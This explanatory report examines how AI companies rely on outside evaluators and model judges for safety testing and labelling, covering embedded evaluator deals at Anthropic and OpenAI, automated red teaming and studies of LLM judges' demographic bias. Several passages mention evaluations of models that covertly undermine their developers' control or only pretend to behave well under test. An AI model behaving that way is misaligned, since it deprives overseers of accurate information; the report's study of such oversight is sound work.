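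Outsiders can't judge this dispute without knowing what the three disclosed, because an AI company has legitimate secrets and an employee can break a confidentiality rule for a good cause. Whoever is right, the colleagues who remain may decide that it is safer not to talk to an evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and makes a broader allegation, that the company has an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet.

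### Evaluators inside the company

The obvious way to reduce career pressure on testers is to use evaluators from outside the company. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. These evaluators can test the model but see little of how the company works.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent external auditors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, in negotiations over how to carry out the pledges, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade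 secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

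Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, on different terms. Apollo Research describes what it agreed to in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The commentator thezvi quotes the terms for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

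| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with staff | Apollo Research; thezvi |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed | thezvi |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models | Transluce |
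| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | thezvi |

This is much less than an employee can see, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

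The GPT-4o case suggests why staff conversations matter. An evaluator who reviewed only the scores for that update would have seen good offline results and a successful trial. The only warning came from comments by a few testers, and comments like those are likely to be in a company's chat system. Von Arx says employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research's evaluators can freely hold substantive discussions only with employees whom the company has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before such a discussion. They can ask to speak to more people, but OpenAI chooses whom to approve, and the employees with the most awkward things to say may be the least likely to be approved.

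Under a second rule, Apollo Research can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm a point and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but nobody can independently confirm evidence such as a tester's sense that a model is slightly off.

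Time is short as well. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

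### Who chooses the outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide which outside organisations they let in, and OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but OpenAI also cited confidentiality when it fired three employees. An evaluator with a reputation for talking freely might fail that screening.

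Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* summarises four requirements Anthropic has published for evaluators. They must have deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to behave well. They must be independent, with no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. They must also have access to training and safeguards, and be free to publish.

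Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, fits the second requirement badly. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for it directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

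The nonprofits have looser ties to AI companies. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments but has received free access and usage credits from several developers. METR still depends on companies' goodwill for future access.

None of Anthropic's four requirements covers whether evaluators differ in background from the staff they check, and they may not differ much. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and left in 2022, partly because she wanted a neutral organisation to do this work. METR had 20 employees when Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in March 2024, and the four whom the reporter met were in their twenties and looked like Berkeley students. This anecdote dates from well before METR's current work and is not reliable evidence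 of the four employees' nationalities, languages or social class.

Financially independent evaluators are freer to report failures, but no more likely to notice them. Those who trained alongside a company's researchers may look in the same places and miss the same things. For some jobs, this shared background hardly matters. Finding out whether a model is covertly undermining its developers takes years of specialised practice, and people with that skill probably resemble the company's own staff. SecureBio shows that a company can also look outside that group for knowledge its staff may lack.

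OpenAI's first four assessments concentrate on how models behave during training and internal use. Only Transluce's, which covers tests for manipulation as well as deception, comes close to examining the kind of failure that GPT-4o's testers partly noticed. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, an omission thezvi objects to. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

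## What changes when models do the labelling and testing

AI companies increasingly give the work of labellers and testers to language models, which are faster and cheaper. People still write the principles these models apply, choose the test cases and check the results. But fewer people are involved, so each person's choices can have a larger effect on the outcome.

### How a model does a labeller's job

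An LLM judge needs a written standard. For the accent joke, a developer might write, "Choose the answer less likely to demean people for how they speak." The judge receives the user's request, the two jokes and this principle, and chooses A or B. Developers often record the probability the judge gives to each letter, not just its choice. If it gives 80% to the weather joke, they can use 0.8 as the label and train a reward model on it, much as they would with human comparisons. This 0.8 is one model's confidence, whereas 0.8 from a pool of human labellers would mean that eight in ten preferred the weather joke.

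Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model answered provocative prompts, criticised each answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. They then had a judge model compare pairs of answers, and used its choices to train a reward model. The judge model replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

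A rubric divides the standard into separate criteria, each worth a set number of points. Suppose a joke gets 5 points for not mocking anyone's speech and 2 for being funny, and the judge finds only the accent joke funny. The weather joke wins by 5 points to 2. If the developer swaps the two values, the accent joke wins by 5 to 2, even though the judge's assessment of both jokes hasn't changed. Training can use the total directly as the reward, without a reward model.

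### How a model does a tester's job

In automated red teaming, a developer describes a kind of harm to an attacking model. The attacker writes a prompt, sends it to the model under test, reads the reply and tries again. A judge decides whether any reply broke the rules. The developer can also train the attacker by rewarding it for successful attacks.

Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, applies this idea to long conversations with simulated users and tools. Anthropic started the first published tests from 111 short instructions, each describing something to investigate.

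Automation makes it easy to run many attempts, but they can all miss the same failures. If an attacking model never tries the regional dialect from the earlier example, running more attempts won't make it more likely to expose that failure.

### How far companies have gone

As well as using human feedback, Anthropic has Claude critique and revise its own answers using a "constitution", a document describing the values and behaviour the company wants (Fortune, 2026). Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the constitution's use in both supervised learning, where a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, call its role in training crucial.

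OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. Chalkidis explains that this doesn't require people to write out the reasoning. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the technique helpful but incomplete, and says different behaviours often need different training methods. It also released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible.

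These accounts show that companies regularly use model judgements in training, but the accounts don't include the ratio of human to model labels. Companies also still buy a lot of human judgement from vendors such as Mercor.

There is less evidence about red teaming. Most of the methods that Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed were automated, but that doesn't show how much of any company's testing is automated. OpenAI and Anthropic still bring in outside evaluators, some of whom use AI agents for part of the work.

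### Fewer people, more influence

Claude's constitution is about 20,000 words long. According to its credits, Amanda Askell is the primary author and wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and many other people and several Claude models contributed. OpenAI spreads the work more widely. Any employee can propose changes to its Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

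Researchers already had this kind of power when they wrote the guidelines for human labellers. But 40 labellers each had to interpret those guidelines, so one with an unusual idea of what "demean" means could move the pool's vote by only 2.5 percentage points. If a company uses a single model as the judge and it has the same unusual idea, that idea affects every label. Asking the model again won't help much, because it will probably make the same mistake.

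People also still choose the prompts and decide whether the judge is accurate enough, though these choices are less visible. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, two experts checked the judge by reading 50 answers. If those experts share the judge's blind spot, the check will overstate the judge's accuracy.

Earlier labellers can influence a judge too. OpenAI built a judge to rank answers according to its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that this judge had previously learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. A company could therefore stop hiring labellers and still have their preferences in its new labels.

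### How closely GPT-4 matched human raters

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared five language models' ratings of 350 conversations from the DICES safety dataset with ratings from 112 people. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median person. GPT-4 did better than about 80% of the individual raters, but the newer GPT-4o did no better than the median.

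This is a good result if the alternative is one labeller. It's less impressive compared with a small pool of labellers, since the average of three randomly chosen people had a correlation of 0.72.

A company that replaced these raters with GPT-4 would also have become more tolerant of advice and stricter about prejudice. GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most raters considered unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a subject such as health or money. It flagged 21 conversations that most raters had passed, and in 15 of these the chatbot had either made a biased remark or failed to condemn a hateful one.

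The study couldn't establish whether GPT-4 agreed more with some demographic groups than with others. For example, a random group the same size as the group of Latina women could have had a correlation with GPT-4 anywhere from 0.44 to 0.64. Agreement with GPT-4 also varied about as much within groups as across the whole pool.

When Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe, its answers were almost unrelated to the observed differences. Some of those differences were probably chance, because each group was small, so even a good predictor would have scored poorly. But the result gives companies no evidence that GPT-4 could predict where the groups disagreed.

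### Whose ratings judges match

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a larger study, tested 23 open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were, each on a five-point scale. The same 7,210 texts had also received 43,402 ratings from 971 people.

They compared the probability a model gave to each of the five ratings with the share of a group's members who chose it. Averages alone can hide disagreement. For one comment, two of four men chose the second-lowest rating and two chose the middle. Two of four women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average. But to turn the men's ratings into the women's, one has to move two ratings down one step each and one rating up two steps, which makes four steps among four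 people, or one step per person. The similarity score is:

*similarity = 1 − (average steps moved ÷ 4)*

A rating can move at most four steps on a five-point scale, so identical ratings score 1 and completely opposite ones score 0. The men's and women's ratings here score 0.75.

Models generally matched White and college-educated raters best when the prompt included no demographic information. They matched men and women about equally well. Among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, the average similarity was 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters, or about a fifth of a step on the rating scale. Occhipinti and colleagues write in one passage that most of these models were closer to White raters, and in another that all were.

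Groups with fewer raters can get lower scores simply because one or two people's ratings are an erratic target. When the researchers matched the number of ratings per group to check for this, the gaps shrank, but the groups stayed in the same order for instruction-tuned models.

### When a judge plays a demographic role

A company might try to correct this tendency by telling the judge to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman. Occhipinti and colleagues tested such profiles, using one or two characteristics at a time. The profiles improved the match with the named groups in five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, worsened it in five and left it unchanged in two.

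The effect was worst for offensiveness. A profile reduced instruction-tuned models' similarity to Black raters by 0.074, to Black women by 0.087, and to Asian raters and to women by 0.035 each. The table compares each group's real difference from the average offensiveness rating with the change the profile produced. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point scale is 0.25.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change when the judge received the profile |
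|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The judges exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, and the difference they produced for women was largely not real. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile activates a stereotype of the group.

But the judges also did harm because they tended to rate comments as more offensive than people did, so a profile that raised their ratings usually moved them further from everyone's. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Black raters average 0.35 and a judge starts at 0.45. A profile that adds 0.08 moves the judge to 0.53, and its error grows from 0.10 to 0.18. If the company had first lowered the judge's average to the overall human average of 0.30, the same profile would move it to 0.38, and its error would fall from 0.05 to 0.03.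 The study didn't test this correction, which might help with Black raters but couldn't fix the invented difference for women.

The group figures also call for caution because the offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN, where Maurer and colleagues could not distinguish the gap between Black and White labellers from chance. Occhipinti and colleagues tested many models but compared them all with the same raters, so their margins of error for the profiles' effects show how much the model judges vary, not how much the results might change with different raters.

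The researchers also compared 11 models before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, profiles improved the match with every group. After tuning, they improved the match with White raters, men, and people with a college degree or no more than a high-school education, but worsened it with Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups at the expense of minorities, though the education results don't fit that description well.

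Instruction tuning is a plausible source of the problem, since each pair of models shared the same earlier training. It also made the models better judges overall, raising their average similarity to people by 0.077. But instruction tuning includes example answers, preference data and several training methods, so the comparison can't show that the choice of labellers caused the problem. The models also rated English tweets, comments and emails, which can't show how a leading commercial model would judge chatbot answers.

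### Tests with only simulated raters

In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) took simulation further with Demo-SafetyBench. One language model sorted prompts from DICES into 14 kinds of risk, and another wrote extra prompts for the rarer kinds. This produced 43,050 entries, each with a demographic profile. Three other models then scored how unsafe each prompt was, given its profile.

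The best of the three, GPT-4o, had a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect, and a demographic sensitivity of 0.12, so its scores changed little with the profile. Naseem and colleagues conclude that safety evaluation can reflect different groups' views and still work at scale.

Their figures don't support a claim that strong. A reliable judge gives consistent ratings, but those ratings can all be wrong. Low sensitivity to the profiles could mean that the groups really agree, but a judge that ignored the profiles would get the same result. The profiles are also an odd fit for the prompts, because the demographic details in DICES describe the people who rated the conversations, not those who wrote the prompts.

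Simulated raters can show whether a judge is consistent and whether mentioning someone's race changes its verdict. They can also help a company find prompts worth showing to people. To find out what a group thinks, the company still has to ask members of that group.

### The case for automation

A model judge doesn't get tired after six hours of violent material, and it can apply a revised principle to a million old answers overnight. But the order of the answers can affect its choice, according to earlier research that Occhipinti and colleagues cite. A developer can show it each pair in both orders and average the results, which would be expensive with people.

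Automation can also cover more subjects, if the models produce enough variety. In Demo-SafetyBench, a model increased the number of prompts about privacy violations from 15 to 150, but only 25 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

The strongest practical argument for using models may be that fewer people have to read disturbing material, which distressed testers in the KAIST study. A company could have a model judge the obvious cases and send people only the doubtful ones. People would still need to check some of the obvious cases, or the company would never find out which failures the model misses.

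Anyone can also read and dispute published principles. OpenAI argues that its Model Spec helps the public tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. Anthropic invited criticism of Claude's constitution, and *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, objects to presenting an AI system as something close to a person and recommends basing the constitution's undefined ethical terms on human rights law. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made such a specific criticism of the private standards of its 40 InstructGPT labellers.

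But people who have read a principle may still not know how a judge will apply it. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that its model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different readings of this rule can produce different rankings of the same answers. So outsiders would need to see a judge's verdicts as well as its instructions.

### Asking the public

If a few authors now have more influence, one way to correct this is to let more people help write the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this with about 1,000 Americans in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote the popular ones as principles for training.

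The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. The researchers trained a model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and the two performed similarly in language and maths. The direct effect on Anthropic's products was small. In 2024, the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used with Claude 3.

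OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, drew on a wider population. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own languages. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI generated three of the four answers to represent different opinions, which avoids the near-identical choices that Zhang and colleagues found.

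Participants agreed with OpenAI's judge about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI presents the 80% as broad support for the Model Spec, but some of the agreement could come from the judge's earlier training on human preferences. Running the same judge without the Spec would show how much. OpenAI's announcement also leaves out how often participants agreed with each other, so it's unclear whether 80% is high.

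OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it made the judge agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

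OpenAI's staff then decided what to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on an AI vendor's website, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported political content tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults. In the Model Spec published that October, OpenAI (2025) still commits to preventing targeted manipulation.

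OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing. Participants ranked the answers to each prompt in isolation, and someone who likes a single tailored leaflet may not have considered what happens when a campaign sends out ten million of them. But the refusal also shows that participants, in Coyne's terms, supplied evidence about the public's views and had no authority over the result. OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

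In January 2026, OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of contested prompts with rubrics drawn from a crowd's stated reasons. Scores based on these rubrics predicted rankings that the researchers had not used to build the rubrics. A ranking can show only that a crowd preferred a joke about the weather to one mocking an accent, while a rubric can also record that people objected to the mockery. But if nobody in the crowd has the accent, the rubric may never include that objection.
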